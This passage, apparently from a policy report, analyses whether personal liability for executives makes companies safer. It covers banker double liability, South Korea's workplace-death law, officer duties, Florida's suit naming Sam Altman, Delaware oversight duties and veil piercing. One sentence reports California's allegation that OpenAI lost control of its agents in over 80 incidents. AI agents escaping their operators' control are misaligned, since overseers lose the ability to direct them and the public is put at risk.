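Criminal charges over deaths at work are much rarer. The AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, has counted fewer than 200 federal prosecutions under the main workplace safety law since 1970, a period in which several hundred thousand workers died from injuries on the job. Prosecutions are rare partly because the law makes a death criminal only if the employer wilfully broke a safety standard, and the maximum sentence for a first offence is six months. Many of the deaths also involved no crime, and neither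 count measures how many uncharged executives had committed one.

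## Whether the threat of personal punishment makes companies safer

Prosecutors charge few executives, but a rare punishment could still make companies safer if executives fear it enough. A good test would compare two groups of similar executives, one with more to lose personally. Researchers can seldom arrange such a comparison, but nineteenth-century marriage law happened to create a similar one.

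### Bankers with more or less to lose

In the 1860s and 1870s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, they lost the value of their shares and could also owe up to the shares' face value. Bank presidents often held large stakes. How much creditors could collect from a president depended partly on when he had married. Under the common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's, so his creditors could take it. The New England states passed laws in different years that protected the property of women who married afterwards.

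Suppose a bank president held shares with a face value of $10,000, had $4,000 of other wealth, and had a wife who brought $20,000 to the marriage. If his bank failed, he could owe $10,000. Creditors could collect all of it if the couple had married before the law changed, but only $4,000 if the couple had married after.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks run by managers who married before and after the law, between 1867 and 1880. Managers who married after it had less at stake, and their banks borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. These banks also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

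The study is the best evidence available that personal exposure changes how managers treat risk, because the gap was widest where the law protected the most money. The timing of bankers' marriages was not random, and those who married later were probably younger and perhaps bolder, but boldness alone would not explain that pattern.

Koudijs and colleagues also tested opponents' prediction that personal liability frightens managers into turning down worthwhile projects. They checked which of about 1,000 firms in the 1870 manufacturing census had invested in steam power, an expensive technology at the time. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, and it made no difference whether the bank presidents in charge of that capital had married before or after the law. But steam was already a proven technology by 1870, so lenders might have been more reluctant to back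 something new.

Studies of double liability itself are less consistent. *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compared banks in states with and without it. Double liability seems to have reduced risk-taking, but it did not keep banks stable when distress was widespread. *Does "Skin in the Game" Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) studied the period when New Deal reforms were removing the extra liability. It found that banks whose owners still had it borrowed less and made fewer loans for each dollar of capital, so they could survive larger losses. During the Great Depression, state-regulated banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29 per cent more often than similar banks in neighbouring states whose shareholders owed more.

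The main contrary evidence comes from a study of New York and New Jersey banks between 1925 and 1932, summarized in a Cato Institute research brief. Double liability did not make those banks less risky before the Depression, although their deposits were less prone to runs. The likely explanation is that depositors watched the banks less closely because they expected shareholders to cover the losses, much as insurance can make people less careful.

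States chose their own banking laws, so states with double liability may have differed in other ways. The liability also fell on shareholders, most of whom did not make lending decisions. Still, most of these results agree with the marriage study, as does *The Limits of Limited Liability*, which found more pollution from plants whose parent companies had gained protection from clean-up costs.

### South Korea's law for chief executives

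The date those bankers married did not raise their risk of prison. The most useful evidence about prison comes from South Korea, where the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) took effect in January 2022. Whoever runs a business must set up a safety system with enough staff and money, act to prevent accidents from recurring, make corrections that officials order, and ensure the company follows safety law. If even one worker dies because that person neglected these duties, the penalty is at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000). The Act also covers deaths among the public from certain defective products, public buildings and vehicles, but most cases have involved workers.

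The Act at first covered only businesses with 50 or more employees. In January 2024 it expanded to those with at least five, adding about 837,000 small businesses, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* (2024).

The one-year minimum is less severe than it looks because judges can impose a fine instead and can suspend a prison term of three years or less. By June 2026, trial courts had ruled on 228 defendants, including companies (장, 2026, *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 '집행유예'*). The courts gave prison terms to 107 people but suspended 98 of those terms. They acquitted 16 defendants. Of the 85 managers whose cases were completely finished, only three had received a prison term that was not suspended.

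Cases also take a long time. Of the 1,252 cases that South Korea's National Assembly Research Service examined in 2025, 917 were still under investigation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. A year later, trial courts had still sent fewer than one person to prison per 100 of those cases. A chief executive who followed the news could reasonably expect a death at work to lead to a long investigation and, at worst, a suspended sentence.

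The heaviest punishment so far followed a June 2024 fire that killed 23 workers at Aricell, a lithium battery maker. Batteries had exploded there three times between November 2021 and March 2022. The company did not carry out a risk assessment in 2023. Two days before the fire, another battery from the same production period caught fire, but staff moved the remaining batteries to the workshop and piled them up there.

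A trial court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, to 15 years. The appeal court cleared him of charges about emergency exits and cut the term to four years, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026). In October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that sentence and a seven-year sentence for his son, who ran the company's operations.

The Supreme Court also defined the responsible manager for the first time, as the person with final authority over the business's organization, staff and budget, whatever their title, according to 최 (2026), in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*. A safety chief can take on the duty only with real power to make final decisions, and the head of the business remains responsible for matters that only the head can decide. This addresses fairly well the worry that a founder will give a subordinate the title but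 keep the power. The court also rejected Aricell's defence that it had written rules for assessing risks, because those rules did not specifically account for the danger of lithium fires.

Prosecutors have had more trouble in cases involving larger organizations. A court acquitted the chairman of the Sampyo group over a quarry collapse that killed three workers two days after the Act took effect. The Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* explains that judges want proof of how a leader's specific instructions or use of authority led to the accident. In November 2026 a court convicted the former chief executive of SeAH Besteel, a steelmaker where five workers had died since the Act took effect, but suspended his two-year sentence (김, *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 '집유'…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*, 2026). That month another court acquitted the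 head of an air-cargo handling company in Incheon over a mechanic's death but gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and a team leader (서울신문, *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 '중처법' 무죄*, 2026).

### Whether fewer Korean workers died

Companies have reacted to the Act. Their safety budgets have grown faster than their research budgets as the punishment of chief executives has increased, according to 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026). Large builders have appointed chief safety officers and set up new departments. But Choi Myeong-ki, a safety expert quoted in 비즈한국's *3 Years of the Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, says many of these arrangements exist on paper but do not work properly on building sites.

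Deaths at work have also fallen. The table shows the labour ministry's figures for the first nine months of each year, as reported in Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026).

| Year | Deaths, January to September | Businesses the Act covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 510 | 50 or more employees |
| 2023 | 459 | 50 or more employees |
| 2024 | 443 | 5 or more employees |
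| 2025 | 457 | 5 or more employees |
| 2026 | 366 | 5 or more employees |

These figures are hard to interpret because Korean workplaces were already getting safer. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. That is an average fall of about 6 per cent a year. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of deaths in the table fell by less than 4 per cent a year. The comparison is rough because one measure is a rate and the other a count, but it gives no sign that the Act sped up the improvement in its first years.

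A slump in building probably also accounts for some of the fall. Construction deaths dropped from 341 in 2022 to 276 in 2024, but the number of new building projects fell by about 24 per cent in 2023 and another 6 per cent in 2024.

Park, Woo and Lee, in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, used national accident statistics from 2017 to 2023 to compare the change in businesses that the Act covered with the change in those it did not yet cover. This method is better because a slump or long-term improvement that affected both groups equally would cancel out. They found no statistically significant fall in injuries or deaths, although rates of occupational disease fell in construction.

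This is the strongest study of the Act, but it covers only the first two years. No Korean court sent a chief executive to prison under the Act until April 2023, so for much of that time nobody knew whether judges would do so. Small businesses also knew that the Act would apply to them from 2024 and may have started to prepare, which would hide part of any effect. The lack of a statistically significant result does not rule out a modest effect, which could be lost in the normal variation between years.

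Deaths then fell by a fifth in the first nine months of 2026. The timing would fit a delayed response to Park's 15-year sentence, which the trial court imposed in September 2025. But the government began a campaign of tougher inspections at about the same time, and Xinhua attributes the fall to those inspections and to better workplace safety measures. By 2026 the Act applied to all but the smallest businesses, so there was no good comparison group for separating the two explanations.

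*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to show that harsher punishment for executives does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control executives have over their workers. Executives with little control over the shop floor can fear punishment and still be unable to do much about the danger. This objection applies less to decisions the chief executive can make alone, such as when to release a product.

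### Officers' duties in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand give company officers a more specific duty. Laws that most Australian states have had since the early 2010s, and New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015, require every officer to exercise due diligence to make sure the company meets its safety obligations. Officers must understand the main hazards, provide the money and procedures to control them, and check that people follow those procedures.

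The best-known conviction is that of Tony Gibson, former chief executive of Ports of Auckland. In August 2020 a container fell from a crane and killed Pala'amo Kalati, who was working on a ship at night. The port had rules to keep workers away from containers being lifted, but workers did not always follow them. In November 2024 a judge convicted Gibson of failing to exercise due diligence, and he was later fined NZ$130,000. Gibson had safety specialists working for him, and the judge accepted that he cared about safety, but he had not made sure that he knew how the work was really done, especially on night shifts.

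The duty is harder to enforce when prosecutors know little about what happened in the boardroom. In 2023 a New Zealand judge dismissed charges against three directors of the company that owned Whakaari, a volcanic island where an eruption had killed 22 people. Prosecutors had not produced enough evidence of what each director had or had not done.

All Australian states and territories have created industrial manslaughter offences, most with maximum sentences of 20 or 25 years for individuals. The people convicted have mostly run small businesses. In Queensland's first case, in 2020, a court fined Brisbane Auto Recycling A$3 million after a forklift killed a worker. Its two directors received suspended sentences for the lesser offence of reckless conduct.

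Deaths are too rare for a simple comparison between states to show whether these laws work, even though the staggered adoption dates help. The Australian Capital Territory had its offence by 2004, Queensland followed in 2017 and several other states waited until the 2020s. If a state normally has about 50 deaths a year, chance alone will often move the total up or down by seven, so the effect of a law that prevented one death in ten would be almost impossible to detect for years. A study would have to combine several states over a long period, or count serious injuries as well. Without such a study, the convictions are evidence that courts can hold senior people responsible, but not that the laws have saved lives.

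### Senior managers in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish bank leaders because responsibility was spread across committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, is meant to prevent this by assigning responsibility in advance. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but reversed this before the rule took effect.

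Under this arrangement, one named person would be responsible for release decisions, so a prosecutor or regulator in the hypothetical case would not need to reconstruct who had made this one.

The official evidence on the regime is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed thought that the regime had improved behaviour. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and few would have wanted to report that their managers' behaviour had not improved. The evaluation also had no comparison group, because the regime applied to all banks at once. It is reasonable evidence that firms now record responsibilities more clearly, which their staff can observe, but poor evidence that they take fewer dangerous risks.

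Regulators have punished few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, about £82,000 over a computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca's case is closer to a safety decision, because he relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without properly checking them. In 2025 the government and regulators proposed to simplify the regime because firms complained of its cost.

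Parliament also created a criminal offence, often called reckless bank management, in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. A senior manager commits it by taking a decision, or failing to prevent one, while aware that it could cause the bank to fail. The manager's conduct must fall far below what could reasonably be expected, and the decision must cause the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years.

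No one is known to have been prosecuted for this offence since it came into force in 2016. That could be because few British banks have failed, and the offence may still have made managers more careful. But without prosecutions, researchers have nothing to measure and managers have little reason to think that anyone would use the offence against them. Like a homicide charge, it also spares managers who were just as reckless but whose bank survived by luck.

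### Likely penalties and harsh ones

Research on corporate crime more generally suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the length of the sentence. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review, did not find that punishment by itself reliably reduced offending by companies or individuals. Regulation, including inspections, had more promising but still mixed results, and combinations of measures did best. The studies differed greatly in which offences they covered and how they measured them, and many could not rule out other explanations. The review therefore gives more reason to doubt that harsh penalties are enough than to conclude that they have no effect.

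California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared these with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The penalties for violations were usually modest and fell on the company. Inspections that were certain to happen seem to have reduced injuries, unlike Korea's early, uncertain threat of prison. However, the two studies measured different workplaces, and the inspectors also told managers what needed fixing.

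Publicity can extend the deterrent effect of a penalty to companies that nobody has inspected. The American workplace safety regulator issued a press release whenever a penalty exceeded a set amount, and Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened after penalties just above and just below that amount. A single press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry by about as much as 210 inspections would have. This supports the idea that a conviction deters more than damages alone, because other managers hear about it. It also suggests that publicity can provide some of that deterrence without a prison sentence.

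Neither study tested personal punishment, but they help explain why the Korean results are weak. Although the Act sharply raised the maximum penalty, executives still had little chance of serving it.

### From common accidents to rare disasters

The evidence on personal financial loss is better than the evidence on prison. It comes from New England bankers in the 1870s. Those with more at stake had prepared better for a deep depression, which is rare, as catastrophes are. This counts against the view that managers simply ignore unlikely losses. But these bankers had lived through a panic in 1857, whereas an AI developer's executives may be deciding about a kind of failure that has never happened.

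The findings on bankers may also not apply to rich founders. A banker whose wife's savings were at risk could lose a comfortable life, but a personal fine adds little to what a very rich executive already stands to lose, as the earlier release example showed. The fine would also deter founders only if they believed that neither insurance nor the company would pay it.

Prison could matter more to such a person because it cannot be shared or reimbursed. The Korean study does not settle this, partly because most of the convicted executives stayed out of prison and partly because it covers ordinary accidents. A manager at a large builder may see several deaths in a career and can learn which precautions prevent them. Frequent accidents also make punishment more likely while the manager is still in the job. When catastrophes are rare, a manager who ignores a warning will most likely see nothing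 happen, and may take that as proof that the warning was exaggerated.

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether a law has worked. Suppose an industry has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and personal liability halves it. Over 20 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe rises from about 82 per cent to about 90 per cent. The most likely outcome is no catastrophe with or without the law, even though halving the risk is very valuable.

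To test whether personal liability makes companies safer, researchers would have to measure the decisions that come before a disaster. Their best opportunity would be a law that phased in liability for executives at dangerous sites, such as chemical plants, with each site's starting date chosen by lot. Inspectors could then make surprise visits to sites where liability had begun and sites where it had not, and record overdue repairs, disabled alarms and unfinished safety tests. These visits would be more reliable than company records, because liability might lead managers to report fewer problems, which would look like an improvement. If executives were also assigned by lot to face either a fine or prison, the same study could compare the two threats.

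A cheaper study could use existing Korean records to compare businesses just above and just below 50 employees in 2022 and 2023. Researchers would need injury records for individual businesses, and would have to check whether firms had split up or stopped hiring to stay below the limit. Lawmakers could learn much more about ordinary accidents from the results, but little about how an AI company decides whether to delay a release. To study that, researchers would need to measure how often developers postpone a release after a safety warning, and whether they do so more often once a named executive is held responsible for the decision.

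## Suing executives and owners: personal fault, the duty of oversight and veil piercing

In the hypothetical case, the families of the 500 dead could sue the chief executive under a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor has to meet. They would not have to pierce the corporate veil first, though people often assume they would. Veil piercing is a way to make a company's owners pay the company's debts. Executives who personally do something wrongful are liable for it themselves, even if they hold no shares.

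If a courier runs over a pedestrian while driving the firm's van, the pedestrian can sue both the firm and the courier. Limited liability does not protect the courier. The same principle applies to a chief executive, although it is usually harder to show that a decision made in an office injured someone than that a driver did.

### What counts as taking part

Under the personal participation rule, officers are liable for civil wrongs they commit or direct. Most disputes are about how closely the officer has to be involved. The California Supreme Court took a fairly broad view in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). A woman in a condominium complex had put up her own outdoor lights after a burglary, and the directors of the owners' association ordered her to remove them. On the first night without the lights, an intruder attacked and robbed her.

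The court held that she could sue the directors as individuals. She would have to show that they knew, or should have known, of a danger under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it. She would also have to show that a prudent person with the same information would have acted differently.

The chief executive who read the memo fits this test well, because the memo described the danger and the executive controlled the release. A chief executive who left every release to a deputy would be harder to sue. In California, the words "should have known" would help the families, but some other American courts are reluctant to hold officers liable merely for failing to act.

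English law can require more knowledge. In *Lifestyle Equities*, the trade mark case described earlier, the company was liable even though it was not at fault. The UK Supreme Court held that directors who cause a company to commit such a wrong are liable only if they know the essential facts that make it wrongful. The two directors did not know those facts, so they did not have to pay.

### Florida's case against Sam Altman

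Florida's civil suit of 1 June 2026 is the most prominent attempt to apply the participation rule to an AI executive. Attorney General James Uthmeier said he had named Altman, the chief executive, as a defendant because Altman was "very central" to pushing some of ChatGPT's features, GDN Online reported.

The complaint's broadest allegations are that Altman personally directed safety policy and chose which features to release. These come close to describing a chief executive's ordinary work, and a court might want more detail. The strongest specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI brought the launch forward to the day before a Google release and tested the model for one week instead of the months it needed. The Attorney General also alleges that when safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled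 them". If true, this closely resembles the decision in the hypothetical case.

The complaint also describes two occasions when Altman allegedly misled colleagues about safety checks. In December 2022 he told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but the panel had not approved some of them. In 2023 he said that the company's lawyers thought a new model did not need a safety review, and the general counsel replied that he was "confused" about where Altman had got that impression.

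Much of this comes from press reports, especially a *New Yorker* article, and quotations in the press are not usually enough to prove a case at trial. Florida would need testimony from the witnesses themselves or OpenAI's internal documents.

The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts in the complaint, nine of which name Altman.

| Claim | Counts | Names Altman? | What may be hardest to prove against him |
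|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair and deceptive trade practices | 4 | Yes | That he took a direct part in them |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | Yes | That his own carelessness caused harm in Florida |
| Strict product liability | 2 | Yes | That ChatGPT is a product and he is one of its suppliers |
| Public nuisance | 1 | Yes | That his conduct harmed the public's health or safety |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | No | Not applicable |

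The fraud count leaves out Altman, which is odd because several pages of the complaint describe his alleged dishonesty. This is probably because fraud requires a false statement to the person it harmed. The count is about OpenAI telling consumers that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, but most of Altman's alleged lies were to his own board and colleagues.

The trade practices counts may be the easiest to win. A Florida appeal court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that individuals who took a direct part in improper dealings are liable under the state's consumer protection law, without any need to pierce the corporate veil. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which in practice is close to negligence. According to the complaint, ChatGPT has millions of users in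 Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, though a court might count violations very differently.

The strict liability counts against Altman are weaker because strict product liability normally applies to businesses that make or sell a product. Altman can argue that OpenAI supplies ChatGPT and that he only works for the company.

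Causation may be the main obstacle to the negligence counts. The gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting exchanged more than 270 messages with ChatGPT, The Next Web reports. Altman had no part in those messages, so Florida would have to connect them to one of his decisions and show that a more careful decision would probably have prevented the harm. The decision to shorten GPT-4o's testing has a more direct link to injuries, because the complaint names five people who used that model "to devastating effect".

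When Florida sued OpenAI, the company denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). In three private suits over the university shooting, OpenAI argues that it isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the second argument succeeded in Florida's case, it would defeat the two product liability counts but not the claim that Altman was negligent.

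An earlier ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* favours the state on that point. A mother sued a chatbot company and its two founders after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to continue so far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The judge did not decide whether the founders were personally liable, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

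The only reported ruling in Florida's own case is about which court should hear it. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The complaint cites a federal law on children's online privacy, but only to support claims under Florida law. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

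On 28 September Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Naming Altman matters because an order against him could still bind him if he left OpenAI for another developer, and because a judge can jail someone who disobeys a court order, even in a civil case.

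California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names no executive so far, but one allegation could lead to a claim against one. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An executive who approved the lower figure, knowing it was misleading, would have personally taken part in deceiving the public.

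### What directors and officers owe the company

Shareholders can also sue on the company's behalf over a breach of the duty of oversight. The modern duty comes from *In re Caremark* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this.

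Chancellor William Allen thought the claim would probably fail and approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing. He said directors must make sure that the company has a reasonable system for reporting problems to them, but would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court explained that shareholders can win by showing either that directors never tried to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored the problems reported through it. In both cases the directors must have known that they were failing in their duty, which makes the failure bad faith.

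Courts dismissed most of these suits early until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. The company made little except ice cream, yet its board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. The Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders could sue the directors. It reasoned that managers' compliance with food safety regulations did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor a risk central to the business.

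The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular system for hearing about it. They also alleged that after the first 737 MAX crash, directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the suit continue, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

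A frontier developer's board could avoid Blue Bell's mistake fairly easily by creating a safety committee and keeping minutes. A plaintiff would then have to prove that the directors ignored the committee's reports, which is much harder. If they discussed the memo for an hour and then foolishly allowed the release, they were careless but probably acted in good faith.

The law in other countries can be stricter. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note that staff often use AI agents without the company's approval, and conclude that directors ought to know about any resulting harm. They cite the two leading Delaware cases and Australian authorities, but their conclusion is much more secure in Australia, where a statute requires directors to take reasonable care. Delaware requires bad faith, and "ought to have known" falls well short of that.

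In *McDonald's* (2023), the court extended the duty to officers, who are closer to the decision than directors. Most officers have to watch for problems only in their own departments, but a chief executive is responsible for the whole company. The court still required bad faith. A few weeks later it dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to reports of sexual harassment, even if imperfectly.

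The chief executive who read the memo made the decision, so shareholders may have a better claim for gross negligence than for failing to oversee someone else. Gross negligence is easier to prove than the bad faith that an oversight claim requires. An exculpation clause would block a gross negligence claim against a director, but it does not protect officers in suits on the company's behalf.

Both claims are harder to win because Delaware courts let managers take business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, reasoning that the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for misjudging a business risk. An executive could argue that a 2 per cent chance of product failure was also a business risk. Oversight claims are more likely to succeed when managers ignore a danger that the law already regulates, such as contaminated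 food or unsafe aircraft.

AI safety laws could therefore matter more to executives than the small penalties suggest. From 2028, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework will violate the Illinois law. Delaware courts consider it bad faith to knowingly cause a company to break the law, even if the violation is profitable. A chief executive who knowingly ignored the framework could cost the company a few million dollars in penalties and face a much larger claim from its shareholders.

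Before suing, shareholders must normally ask the board to act, or show that at least half of its members could not consider the request impartially. An independent board can therefore protect a chief executive by deciding not to sue. A founder who dominates the board loses some of this protection, because shareholders can argue that the directors are afraid to sue. This gives outside shareholders some power over a founder whom nobody inside the company can discipline.

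Any damages go to the company. If the chief executive in the hypothetical case paid it an entire $50 million fortune, and the company had $2 billion to meet claims of $5 billion, the families would receive 41 cents on the dollar instead of 40. If the company could already pay the families in full, they would get nothing more, and the money would benefit the shareholders.

Shareholders can also lose the right to bring the claim in a takeover. After the explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine, shareholders accused its directors and Don Blankenship of knowingly allowing safety violations. In 2011 a Delaware judge thought the claims were probably strong enough to go forward, but refused to block Massey's sale to another coal company, Alpha Natural Resources. Massey's right to sue passed to Alpha with the rest of the company, so in 2017 the court dismissed the former shareholders' suit.

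### When courts reach the owners

Veil piercing is useful when the company cannot pay and its owners can. American courts use slightly different tests, but most ask whether the owner and company were really separate and whether respecting that separation would lead to fraud or injustice. Evidence that they were not separate includes mixed bank accounts, missing records and an owner who treats the company's money as their own. Courts also consider undercapitalization, meaning the owner never gave the company enough money for the risks of its business. An unpaid debt alone is not usually enough to show injustice, because every bankruptcy leaves debts unpaid.

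A company can sometimes have very little capital without making its owner liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to a company with two cabs and $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum. Carlton, the company's owner, had shares in ten such companies. The state's highest court held that the pedestrian's complaint had not given sufficient grounds for making Carlton pay. The court thought that if $10,000 was too little insurance for a taxi, the legislature should raise the minimum. California's Supreme Court had been less tolerant in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), where a girl drowned in a public pool run by a company with no substantial assets. It held that an owner who takes an active part in a business with so little capital can be liable for its debts.

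England's rule is narrower. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court generally limited piercing to cases where someone uses a company to evade a legal duty they already have. Setting up a thinly funded company before doing something dangerous does not normally qualify, because the duty to the victims arises later.

Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), the first large count of American rulings, found that courts pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of roughly 1,600 cases. They did so less often for tort victims (31 per cent) than for people with contracts (42 per cent), which is surprising because people with contracts could have checked the company's finances or demanded a personal guarantee. Peter Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) examined 2,908 cases and found that nearly half succeeded, with tort claims doing slightly better than contract claims.

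These percentages make piercing look much easier than it is. They cover only cases that ended in a written ruling, so they omit victims who settled or who never sued because they had no chance. Thompson also found no case in which a court pierced the veil to reach the shareholders of a public company. The successful claims involved corporate groups or companies with very few owners.

Later research suggests that undercapitalization may matter less than the tests imply. For *Finding Order in the Morass* (2014), Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts used software to analyse the text of more than 9,000 rulings. They concluded that the rulings are better explained as attempts to prevent fraud, enforce particular statutes or treat creditors fairly in bankruptcy than as applications of the usual list of factors.

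Shareholders in a large AI developer are therefore unlikely to be held liable through veil piercing. The $50 billion company in the earlier release example could not pay for a $200 billion disaster, but it has real capital, proper accounts and many shareholders. Piercing is more likely against an owner who drains money from the company as claims approach, or who runs dangerous experiments through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

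### Making shareholders pay

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed abolishing limited liability for torts. They did not object to keeping it for contracts, because a lender can charge more for the risk or ask for a guarantee. Each shareholder would owe unpaid tort damages in proportion to their holding, so nobody would have to pay a bankrupt shareholder's portion.

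In the release example, a $200 billion disaster would use up the company's $50 billion and leave $150 billion unpaid. A pension fund with 1 per cent of the shares would owe $1.5 billion and lose shares worth $500 million. If every shareholder could pay, their combined expected loss from releasing early would be 2 per cent of $200 billion, or $4 billion. That is more than the $2 billion gain, so the shareholders as a group would want the company to wait.

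The chief executive might still want to take the risk. With 2 per cent of the shares and $500 million in other assets, the executive would owe $3 billion after a catastrophe but could lose at most $1.5 billion. A 2 per cent chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $30 million, which is less than the executive's $40 million share of the gain. The rule would therefore work mainly by giving other shareholders a reason to stop the executive, which they could do only if they had enough votes.

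Shareholders might try to escape liability by selling when a disaster looked likely, so Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned the shares when managers realized that claims were highly probable or when victims sued, whichever came first. A memo about a 2 per cent risk would not trigger this rule, so an investor who heard about it could still avoid liability by selling.

Joseph Grundfest replied in 1992 that financial markets would defeat the proposal. Investors from whom courts struggle to collect, such as foreign funds with no other assets in the country, would buy the shares of dangerous companies. Everyone else could bet on these companies through contracts that carried no liability. Janet Cooper Alexander added that a state's courts may have no power over shareholders who live elsewhere. Hansmann and Kraakman answered that evasion on this scale would be expensive and legislatures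 could restrict it.

History offers some support for their optimism. Until 1931, California made shareholders liable for their proportionate part of a company's debts, and its companies still sold shares to the public. Mark Weinstein (2003) found no clear change in share prices when the state adopted limited liability. But Grundfest's objection seems stronger now than it was then, when investors could not move money abroad in seconds and few Californian companies could have caused $200 billion of damage.

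### Parent companies and pollution

Limited liability also protects parent companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that its subsidiary had run. Some lower courts had held parents liable simply for controlling a subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and held that a parent is liable under the federal clean-up law only if a court pierces the veil or the parent itself ran the polluting plant.

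The second of these is a version of the participation rule that applies to companies. One of the parent's employees, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a large part in handling the plant's environmental problems. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that a lower court could decide whether this meant the parent had been running the plant.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared factories in parts of the country where this ruling had given parent companies more protection with factories where the law was already similar. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent more where parents had gained protection. The factories were not producing more, and Akey and Appel attribute the rise to less investment in pollution control. The effect was larger when the subsidiary was closer to insolvency, as the judgment-proof argument predicts.

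This is some of the best modern evidence that owners' exposure to liability affects safety, because the Supreme Court changed the rule for many companies at once, for reasons unrelated to how much each one polluted. However, the evidence concerns routine emissions, and the parent company's money was at stake rather than its managers' personal wealth.

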